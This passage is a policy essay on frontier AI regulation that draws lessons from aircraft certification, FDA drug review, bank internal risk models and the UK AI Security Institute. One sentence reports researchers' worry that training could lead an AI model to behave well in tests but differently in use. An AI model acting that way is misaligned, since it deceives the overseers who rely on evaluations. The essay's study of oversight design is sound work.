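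LSE Business Review's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) describes an anonymous reporting system that the FAA set up in 1976 to learn from less serious errors as well. An independent unit at NASA runs it and receives thousands of reports a month, many from pilots who gain immunity for admitting a mistake. Pilots might be less frank if they had to report to the agency that can punish them.

Concorde was built without this experience. Its speed required a new wing shape, new alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, compared with about 232 million by 737s over the same period. One Concorde crashed, in 2000. A single crash is weak evidence, but one in 50,000 flights is a far worse rate than for ordinary airliners. Downer thinks regulators should have refused to approve Concorde because it was so unlike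 anything they knew.

The MAX, by contrast, seemed to be a small change to a very familiar airliner. FAA rules let a manufacturer leave the unchanged parts of an approved design out of a new assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed these rules, and that the rules worked for assessing changes separately but not for assessing how they interact. The 737's long record was a good guide to the parts that had stayed the same, but it offered little evidence about MCAS, which had never flown on an airliner before.

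Feedback also has to lead to action. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots which procedure to follow if the stabiliser moved by itself. It estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

Like airliners, frontier AI models are used so often that common faults appear quickly. But developers replace their models within months, and each new one can do things its predecessor couldn't, so a good record may be weak evidence that the next release is safe. It can also be hard to tell that a model has contributed to harm, whereas an airliner crash is obvious. For everyday faults, a regulator could probably leave much of the checking to developers and monitor the results, much as the FAA does. It can't do this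 for an engineered epidemic, because there would be no series of smaller epidemics to show whether the developers' checks worked.

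## Medicines: a regulator that re-examines the company's data

The FAA often lets a manufacturer's engineers judge whether their own aircraft meets the rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on companies to develop new medicines and run the trials, but it sets the standard of proof those trials must meet, and its own staff check the company's analysis of the results. It does this even though a company that has worked on a molecule for ten years knows it much better than any FDA reviewer does.

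### From inspecting medicines to demanding evidence

The FDA's powers were once much weaker. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes a 1906 law that let the federal government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, but not block most new ones. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

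In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier and was one of seven full-time doctors reviewing drugs there. Kelsey thought much of the safety evidence amounted to testimonials. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the FDA's 60-day review period began again. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linking long-term use of the drug to nerve damage, and she later asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in West Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with severe malformations in babies. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

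Kelsey knew less about thalidomide than Merrell did, but Merrell didn't know about the birth defects either. Her task was to recognise which evidence was missing, and her earlier research on malaria drugs helped. In the 1940s she had found that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine the way adult rabbits could. So a regulator's specialists may bring relevant knowledge from outside the company's field.

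In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was safe and also, through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that it worked. But few people knew how to run such studies. In an article for the FDA, Bren cites the agency's Robert Temple as saying that the early trials were full of problems. FDA experts studied what had gone wrong and wrote rules and guidance to correct it.

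In 1963 the FDA divided human trials into three phases. Phase I usually checks for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, while Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. According to Carpenter and Ezell, cancer researchers, especially at the government's National Cancer Institute, had a critical influence on this sequence.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, tells this history in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He says in Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the book took 12 years and drew on more than 100 archival collections. Carpenter argues that the FDA's power depends on its reputation, and that part of this power is "conceptual". In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, former FDA employee learninghealthadam explains conceptual power as the agency's ability to shape what people mean by a "safe and effective" drug.

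This weakens the first premise of the developers' argument, that whoever writes a standard must understand the product closely. The FDA mostly needs to know how to evaluate evidence, a skill it can apply to one product after another. Its reviewers also see the failed trials of many companies.

### How a review works

A company must show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the FDA can keep the drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* contrasts this with enforcement after a product is on sale, which often comes too late to repair the harm.

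Before testing a drug on people, a company tells the FDA what it plans to do. The two usually meet before the large Phase III trials to discuss how many patients to enrol, how to analyse the results, and which "endpoint" to use, the outcome used to judge whether the drug has worked. If the company could choose the endpoint after the trial, it might measure twenty outcomes and report the one that happened to look best.

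The company then submits its results, including records for individual patients, and the agency's statisticians can repeat the analysis or try a different one. In an invented example, 200 people take a new drug and 200 take a placebo. In the drug group, 60 people drop out, mostly because of side effects, and 84 of the remaining 140 improve, which is 60%. In the placebo group, 20 drop out and 90 of the remaining 180 improve, which is 50%, so the drug seems to help. But if the statisticians count everyone who dropped out as a failure, the figures become 42% (84 of 200) for the drug and 45% (90 of 200) for the placebo, and the advantage disappears. A reviewer who saw only the company's 60% and 50% would have missed this.

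In 2000 a medical journal published six months of results from a large trial of the painkiller Celebrex. The results suggested that Celebrex caused fewer ulcer complications than older painkillers. But the trial had run longer than six months, and FDA reviewers had the rest of the data. They found no significant difference in those complications over the full period.

European regulators long accepted summaries of trial data and had easier approval standards. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe later moved towards the American approach, although one might have expected countries to compete for drug companies by relaxing their rules.

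The FDA also asks committees of outside experts for advice, particularly on difficult cases. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, reports that the FDA usually follows the committees' recommendations and is usually more cautious than they are when it doesn't. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the FDA has at some time delegated virtually every part of its reviews except the final approval. So the FDA delegates too, but it can choose advisers who don't work for the applicant.

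The prospect of review also leads companies to run more tests, because the FDA is likely to demand more evidence than they would on their own. They also have good reason to keep the agency's trust, since much of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve. The FDA usually knows which trials are under way, because companies have to register the drugs they are studying. It can therefore ask about missing results, whereas the regulator in the models of disclosure had to guess why a company was silent.

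### New drugs without new laws

The 1962 law doesn't specify how to test a gene therapy or a treatment for a disease discovered later. FDA reviewers work out what "adequate and well-controlled" means for each product, and the agency puts the lessons into guidance. During the AIDS epidemic, patients protested that they couldn't wait years for trials to show which drugs prolonged life. In 1992 the FDA created a faster route, called accelerated approval, by writing a regulation under its existing powers. A drug can qualify if it improves a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

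This is a fairly strong reply to the pacing problem. Congress sets a broad requirement, and an agency with specialists adapts it to each product. *From Principles to Rules* suggests starting AI regulation in much the same way.

But flexibility allows weaker evidence as well as newer methods. A drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, so the FDA often asks for further studies after approval. Manufacturers have much less reason to finish these studies quickly once the drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 commitments to do such studies for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of them.

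Other critics think the FDA demands too much. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion piece, recounts two early studies of the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that it had slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, leaving consumers worse off overall. A year later William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer for some treatments than people in other developed countries did. It is hard to count the drugs that never reached the market, and harder to know how many would have worked.

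The same piece gives an example of a technical rule that depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. Under the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, one analysis put the best threshold at about 24 to 28%, because rejecting a useful drug harms these patients much more than trying a useless one. Statisticians can calculate the threshold only after someone has decided how bad each mistake would be.

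### Paying for expertise

By the 1980s companies and patients were complaining about slow reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

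By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The agency had promised to decide on 90% of new applications within ten months, and it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for salaries if it missed its targets.

Reviewers changed the timing of their approvals in response to the deadlines. For urgent drugs, which have a six-month limit, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Carpenter and colleagues found no such peak before the deadlines existed.

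Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked in 2008 whether drugs approved just before a deadline were less safe. They looked for drugs that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons, or that received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. They first reported such problems for 14% of the last-minute approvals and 3% of the other drugs. After the FDA pointed out errors, they revised the figures to 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. Those are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so misclassifying a few would noticeably change the comparison.

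The 2012 paper used several measures of safety and took into account the disease each drug treated and how novel the drug was. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The authors suspect that reviewers cut short the final discussions of labels and ways to manage risks.

The FDA has disputed the link. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* quotes its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, as saying that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready". In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the data and added other possible explanations to the analysis. The relationship was then neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer, as Carpenter did. *Black Box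 Warnings and Drug Safety*, which Nardinelli wrote with Begosh, Goldsmith and others, found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law.

Those last results don't rule out a deadline effect, because extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadlines made a few worse. But difficult drugs may be more likely to still be under review when a deadline approaches, and they might have caused problems anyway. The evidence that the deadlines caused harm is suggestive, and the size of any effect is very uncertain.

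The FDA's fees do show that an industry can pay for public expertise without employing the experts, which is relevant to Hassabis's proposal for an AI testing body funded mostly by industry. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and drug companies negotiate with the agency over what they get in return. An AI regulator might be safer with a compulsory levy that didn't depend on how fast it approved models.

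### Reviewers who leave and facts that never arrive

Higher pay in industry also draws reviewers away. In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked the later careers of 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry, or 58% of those who left and 27% of the whole group.

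Bien and Prasad counted jobs, so their figures can't show whether any reviewer was lenient. A reviewer who hopes to work in industry might avoid offending companies, or might try to become known for rigour, because companies value people who can predict what the FDA will demand. In either case, the FDA loses experience when the reviewer leaves. Staff also move between AI laboratories and government.

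In a more troubling case, the FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin in December 1995 with a label that said its delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". No clinical trial had tested this. Sales staff at its maker, Purdue Pharma, used the claim to reassure doctors. People who misused the drug found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. The FDA removed the sentence from the label in 2001. By then, Curtis Wright, the medical officer who led the review, had left the agency and taken a job at Purdue.

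Wright's move doesn't prove that he had favoured the company. But the FDA could have seen that the sentence lacked evidence without knowing more about the drug. It had strict rules for proving that a medicine relieved pain but didn't apply them to a claim about addiction, which turned out to matter more.

Re-examining data also can't reveal what a company leaves out. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* concluded that, for ten of 15 drugs with very serious side effects, the FDA had overlooked the danger in its first review and the manufacturer had hidden evidence of it. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. In another case, lawyers discovered in 2010 that a manufacturer had a 1993 report of tissue damage in mice from gadodiamide, a substance used in medical scans.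 As with the 737 MAX, specialists couldn't assess facts they never received, although the threat of criminal penalties gives companies a reason to disclose them.

### What happens when the staff go

The FDA has recently lost much of its expertise. In April 2025 it cut about 3,500 posts, affecting more than one in six employees, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. The agency says it lost one-fifth of its review staff that year (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*).

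The FDA's output has changed less than one might expect. BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026) counts 56 novel treatments approved in 2025, compared with 59 in 2024. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the agency made 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, but that novel approvals rose from 19 to 26. Timeliness seems to have suffered more. BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* (2026) cites an RBC Capital Markets estimate that the agency met its deadlines about 75% of the time in the second half of 2025.

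These figures are weak evidence of the quality of the reviews. Vioxx, a painkiller approved in 1999, stayed on sale until 2004, when its maker withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. If hurried or inexperienced reviewers made similar mistakes in 2025, the evidence may not appear for several years.

Some decisions may also be moving away from the specialists. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* describes a programme that promises very fast reviews for drugs that match "national priorities" and that the White House has used in negotiations over drug prices. FDA staff feared that political appointees were taking over decisions from career scientists. The head of the drug centre declined to sign approvals under the programme. Sara Brenner, then the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, also declined after looking into the legal issues. A government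 spokesman said the programme gave priority to rigorous scientific review.

An agency can lose a fifth of its reviewers in a year, even if its expertise took decades to build. The FDA is trying to recover. By the middle of 2026 it had secured 600 of the 2,200 people it wanted to hire, but in November Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that it was still short of staff. Its leadership is also unsettled. On 1 December Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term.

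### Would approval work for AI?

In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed something like the FDA. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that industry leaders and regulators were also calling for stronger checks before release at the time. Carpenter, an expert on the FDA's history, is more cautious. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They ask whether AI meets the conditions that make this possible for medicines.

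| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | A molecule has a fixed structure | Developers and customers can alter a model after its tests |
| Tests can measure the harm | Researchers know the common dangers, such as liver damage, and how to estimate them | Some dangers are hard to imagine, and nobody can give them reliable probabilities |
| The regulator knows which tests took place | Companies register the drugs they study | Developers keep inconsistent records and may not document internal tests |
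| The regulator knows who is developing what | Few companies work on any one disease, and secret products are hard to sell | Providers of computing power may notice large training runs, but small modifications are harder to detect |

The second condition is the most serious obstacle. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 100 should appear about 30 times among 3,000 people taking a drug. One that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once in a group that size, so drug trials also miss rare harms. Regulators therefore collect reports after approval, when many more people are taking the drug, but that wouldn't work for an engineered epidemic.

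Carpenter and Ezell cite researchers who worry that training could lead an advanced AI model to behave well in tests but differently in use, whereas a drug molecule acts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Approving a model only at release may also be too late. A failed drug endangers no one while it sits on a shelf, but thieves could steal an unreleased model, and its developer could use it internally. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs as well as releases, with even less evidence.

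The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, is more favourable to approval. It compares AI models with medical devices, whose safety can also depend on where people use them and how competent the users are. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to examine the most important safety evidence themselves. They also propose repeated checks, which would partly address the problem of models changing.

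AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications better than the general models behind them. A regulator can test whether software that reads X-rays finds tumours, because the software has a definite purpose and a measurable result. The FDA has authorised many such products, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours approval for frontier AI, puts the number of AI-enabled medical devices at over 800. But approving applications separately wouldn't stop someone from using a general chatbot to plan an attack, since nobody would submit that use for approval.

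Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. The FDA's system began with weaker powers and took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology. Governments could also start by requiring developers to register models and report incidents, then add a veto when tests improve. Waiting is dangerous because both of the FDA's major increases in power followed disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a society might struggle to recover from the worst AI risks.

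An AI regulator could copy the FDA's handling of data without waiting for a full approval system. It could require developers to describe important safety tests before running them, then hand over the complete records instead of a summary score. Its staff could rescore a sample and check whether the developer had left out unfavorable runs. For some narrow risks, the regulator and developer might agree on an outcome to measure. For example, volunteers could attempt a harmless laboratory task with or without a model's help, and the regulator could compare how many succeeded in each group. The result would apply only to the version of the model the volunteers used.

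## Banks: letting firms measure their own risk

The FDA takes a drug company's data but repeats the analysis. Bank regulators went further in 2004, when they agreed to let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and to use those estimates to set how much capital each bank needed to protect it from failure. The banks knew their borrowers better than any supervisor did. Economists could later check the estimates against which borrowers defaulted.

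Capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, helps protect the people the bank owes. Suppose a bank lends out €100, of which €92 comes from depositors and other lenders and €8 from shareholders. If €5 of the loans go bad, the shareholders take the loss, but if €10 go bad, the bank can't repay everyone it owes. Riskier loans require more capital because they are more likely to produce losses that large.

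Banks would rather hold less capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) acknowledges that doing so frees up money for profitable investments. Deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue widen the gap between banks' interests and the public's, because other people bear part of the cost if a bank fails.

### From fixed weights to the banks' own models

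The Basel Committee is a group of bank supervisors and central banks, now from 27 jurisdictions. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories. All loans to companies fell into the same category, with a capital requirement of 8% of the loan. A bank could therefore lend to a risky firm at a high interest rate and need no more capital than for a loan of the same size to a safe one.

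The second accord, Basel II, which the Committee published as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), gave banks a choice. They could keep to a standard approach with mostly fixed requirements, or, if their supervisor approved, use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula written by the Committee turns that probability into a "risk weight", and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by the weight. For an unsecured €100 million loan to a large company, the weights in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) give these requirements:

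| Bank's estimate of the probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 0.75% | 82.78% | €6.62 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €3.96 million |
| Standard approach, no estimate needed | 100% | €8.00 million |

A bank that estimates a borrower's probability of default at 0.5% instead of 1% needs €1.8 million less capital for the same loan. The same reduction in the estimate saves more capital when the borrower already looks safe. Cutting it from 1% to 0.75% saves about €0.8 million, while cutting it from 0.5% to 0.25% saves €1.6 million.

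The Committee, not the banks, decided how much risk was acceptable. Its formula is meant to require enough capital that a bank's losses will exceed it in only one year in 1,000. Supervisors also had to approve every model. In Germany a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to validate the model annually and adjust it if its predictions didn't match actual defaults. Regulators therefore delegated only the measurement of risk, far less than Schmidt would leave to AI companies.

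### What the German loans showed

German loan records allow an unusually clean test of how well this worked. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach. They were mostly the largest banks, because the systems were expensive, and they made about half of the loans.

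Those 45 banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, over up to five years, as supervisors approved the models. In the meantime each bank estimated default probabilities for all of these loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the portfolios it had already moved. If the banks were simply bad at forecasting, their estimates should have been wrong in much the same way for the portfolios they had moved and those they hadn't.

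| Year | Standard approach: predicted | Standard approach: actual | Own models: predicted | Own models: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| 2009 | 2.92% | 2.48% | 1.93% | 2.89% |
| 2010 | 2.64% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 2.30% |
| 2011 | 2.39% | 1.88% | 1.74% | 2.51% |
| 2012 | 2.37% | 1.93% | 1.60% | 2.13% |

The banks' default estimates were accurate or a little too cautious where they had no effect on capital, but too low every year, in both the recession and the recovery, where they did. In 2008, the banks' estimates for the 51,332 loans under their own models implied about 785 defaults, but about 1,570 borrowers defaulted.

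The two groups of loans might have differed in some other way, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to its own model. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. The estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29% lower than the other bank's estimates for the same firm.

The standard-approach loans are an imperfect comparison, because banks submitted their estimates for them while seeking approval for their models and so had some reason to look careful. But that can't explain why the estimates under approved models were lower than the actual default rates.

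### Did the banks know?

A bank usually charges a riskier borrower more. The average interest rate was 8.8% on loans whose risk the banks measured with their own models and 7.9% on the others. For the same firm in the same year, the difference was between 1 and 2 percentage points. So the banks seem to have charged for risk that they left out of the figures they gave supervisors, who did not see the interest rates.

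This is the least certain part of the evidence. Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and the same-firm comparison rests on only 1,677 observations. They also discuss a more innocent explanation, a kind of winner's curse. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so each bank ends up with a disproportionate share of loans it has misjudged. They can't rule this out, though it fits poorly with the higher interest rates.

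The errors also fit the banks' incentives. Among the quarter of loans they rated safest, where a lower estimate saves the most capital, the banks predicted an average default rate of 0.06%. The actual rate was 0.53%, about nine times as high. Among the quarter they rated riskiest, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same firm than better-capitalised banks did. If the formula had used the actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

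Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The problem was concentrated in new loans. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the banks didn't noticeably lower their estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors would have spotted. But they underestimated the risk of loans made in the year after the reform by about a percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. A model that had worked well when nothing depended on it may have become less reliable once loan officers had a reason to leave out bad news that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, such as doubts about its managers.

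The banks did have expertise. The models that supervisors had approved were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. These models ranked borrowers well by risk but underestimated the risk of nearly all of them, much like the well-informed but biased developer in the delegation example.

This is awkward for weaker versions of the expertise argument as well as the strongest. Most proposals for AI, including the one from Schuett and colleagues, have the developer measure how its model behaves and someone else judge the result. Banking regulators divided the work in roughly that way, with a public formula and a public decision about acceptable risk. The banks' measurements were still skewed, because the requirements they faced depended on those measurements.

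### Why supervisors missed it

German supervisors had to assess hundreds of models one at a time. A large bank might have more than 100, with thousands of parameters. Behn and colleagues could pool almost 240,000 yearly observations, but a supervisor looking at one portfolio had far fewer. Suppose the portfolio contained 200 loans from the group the banks rated safest. At the true default rate of 0.53%, there is about a one in three chance that none of them defaults in a given year. If none did, the supervisor would have no reason to doubt the bank's estimate of 0.06%.

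Comparing banks with one another can help, and the Basel Committee tried this internationally. Its study, announced in *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), used data from more than 100 major banks, 32 of which took part in a separate benchmarking exercise on loans to governments, banks and companies. The study found "considerable variation" in banks' average risk weights. Some variation is harmless, since a bank that lends mostly to safe borrowers should have lower weights. The German comparison is more informative on this point because it holds the borrower constant.

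More supervisors might have caught more of the errors. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved over 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that extra staff, or even models built by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever model set the requirement. They lean towards simpler rules. They may be too pessimistic about supervision, since a supervisor with the right data could use their own method, which pools the loans and compares the estimates with defaults and interest rates.

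### The floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on revisions that let banks keep using internal models but limit how far those models can lower their capital requirements. Banks may not use default probabilities below a set minimum, and they have less freedom in estimating them. The main change is an "output floor". *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* says the floor stops banks from reducing modelled requirements below 72.5% of what the revised standard approach would give. If the standard approach requires €10 billion of capital and a bank's models produce €6 billion, the bank must hold €7.25 billion.

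As in the delegation example, where a floor did better than full delegation, the regulator doesn't have to find out which banks' estimates are wrong. The floor also most constrains banks that report unusually little risk, and in Germany the worst underestimates were for the loans that looked safest. But it doesn't constrain most banks. According to the Committee's figures, it would constrain almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021. A bank whose models give 80% of the standard figure would be unaffected, even if an honest estimate would give 95%.

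The Basel Committee had already included a floor in Basel II. For banks using the simpler kind of model, it began at 95% of the 1988 requirement and was due to fall to 80% within two years.

The new floor has been slow to take effect. The revisions were due in January 2022, but the Committee postponed them by a year because of the pandemic and allowed another five years to phase in the floor (JD Supra, *Prudential regulation in 2026*). The Basel Committee (2025) reported in October that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions. As of March 2026, about 75% had introduced the remaining Basel III reforms as a whole or were about to do so, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

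Britain and the United States, two of the largest financial centres, are among the exceptions. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) reports that Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from 1 January 2027, two years later than it first planned. British banks can keep their existing models for trading risks for one more year, so that Britain can still align with the United States. American regulators published new proposals on 19 March 2026. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* presents them as a response to the view that US rules had become too complex and stricter than the international standard.

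German banks began using their own models to calculate capital requirements in 2007, and under the international timetable the floor does not fully apply until 2028. The pacing problem took an unusual form here, in that regulators were slow to take back discretion they had already given banks. This was partly because banks lobbied against the change and partly because no country wanted to move before its competitors.

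### The case for internal models

Regulators had good reasons to try the models and have not abandoned them. A flat requirement treats very different loans alike. Under the Committee's formula, a €100 million loan with a 0.1% chance of default requires €2.4 million of capital, and one with a 5% chance requires €12 million. The flat rule required €8 million for both, which made the risky loan relatively attractive. The floor partly brings this problem back. A bank already at the floor must add €5.80 of capital for every extra €100 it lends to firms in that standard category, however safe they are.

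The approval process was also meant to make banks manage risk better. To get approval, they had to collect data on past defaults, document their methods and use the same ratings in their own lending decisions. The better rankings that Behn and colleagues found are consistent with the process having worked. But supervisors approved the best-developed models first, so the rules may not have caused the improvement.

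Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't, especially to firms that appeared safe, as the reform intended. Behn and colleagues don't weigh this benefit against the greater risk of bank failures. They point out that the gains went to the largest banks, which could afford the systems and whose failure would do the most damage. Critics of the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fear it would give the biggest companies a similar advantage.

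### How far the comparison reaches

Loan defaults are frequent, and everyone can agree on when one has happened, so economists could establish within a few years that the banks' estimates were too low. Engineered epidemics have no such record, so nobody could check a developer's estimate of that risk in the same way. Banking has a mild form of this problem. Jens Weidmann, then head of the German central bank, noted in 2014 that default probabilities are hard to assess for portfolios in which borrowers rarely default. If the incentive to understate risk works similarly in AI, it would probably be strongest, and the understatement hardest to detect, for the rarest and most serious harms.

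A floor at 72.5% also requires a standard figure from which to calculate the percentage. Regulators had one because they wrote the 1988 rules before they let banks use models. AI has no agreed public standard of this kind, and no common unit for adding up refusal training, monitoring and security. A government that wanted to limit developers' discretion with a floor would first have to write at least a crude minimum standard itself.

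Capital also differs from most AI safeguards because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank that misjudges its borrowers may still survive on the capital it holds, but a filter that fails to stop someone from getting help with a weapon does not limit the damage afterwards.

The German method could apply fairly directly to common failures. Before a release, a developer could give the regulator a numerical forecast of how often determined users will get past its safeguards, and the regulator could compare it with the rate outside testers find a few months later. One wrong forecast would prove little, but a developer whose forecasts were always wrong in the same direction would be in the position of the German banks. A developer's own precautions may also be useful evidence, as the banks' interest rates were. If a company assured the regulator that a model was low-risk but kept it away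 from its own sensitive systems, the precaution would be better evidence of what its staff believed than the assurance.

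## Government AI institutes staffed partly from the laboratories

Supervisors needed statisticians to check German banks' models, and governments can usually find statisticians. People who can test a frontier AI model are scarcer, and the companies that build the models compete hard for them. This scarcity is the basis for premise 3 of the developers' argument, that outsiders can't simply hire the expertise they lack. The British government has been trying to hire such people since 2023.

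In November of that year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a government institute to test advanced AI models. He had met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street earlier in the year. He recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even them. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), studies risks including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Sunak created it because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

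### Hiring on special terms

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year. It also has priority use of the government's research supercomputers. *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advertisement for one of its two top jobs, gives a staff of about 200, more than 100 of them technical. Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing the newest models.

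The institute still pays far less than the companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and the advertised salary for the director was £100,000 to £162,500. According to The New York Times, many employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some describe their time in government as a "tour of duty".

AISI's budget has some room for better pay. A hundred specialists at £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, or about £18.7 million with the employer's pension contribution of 28.97%, which is a little over a quarter of its annual funding. But paying each of them $2 million would cost $200 million, more than twice its budget, so AISI can't compete on pay and has to attract people who want something besides money.

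Civil service recruitment rules were a separate obstacle. Departments must normally fill posts through fair and open competition, but AISI's candidates expected to start work about a week after applying. According to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI took the problem in 2024 to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment and published the paper. The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, and the Commission piloted "Class Approvals", which let AISI recruit a small number of people by exception, within limits on the type of role and the method of selection. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its use of the scheme. The Commission later expanded the pilot and extended the approach to other organisations.

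Some of these exceptions cover important posts. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of alignment (the study of whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) and its head of testing, who was approved for 24 months.

Several of AISI's leaders came from the laboratories. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and now advises the prime minister on AI as well. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other staff come from universities and the intelligence agencies. AI companies have no special authority on questions such as how many people would try to misuse a model and what else those people would need, and this mix of staff helps with them.

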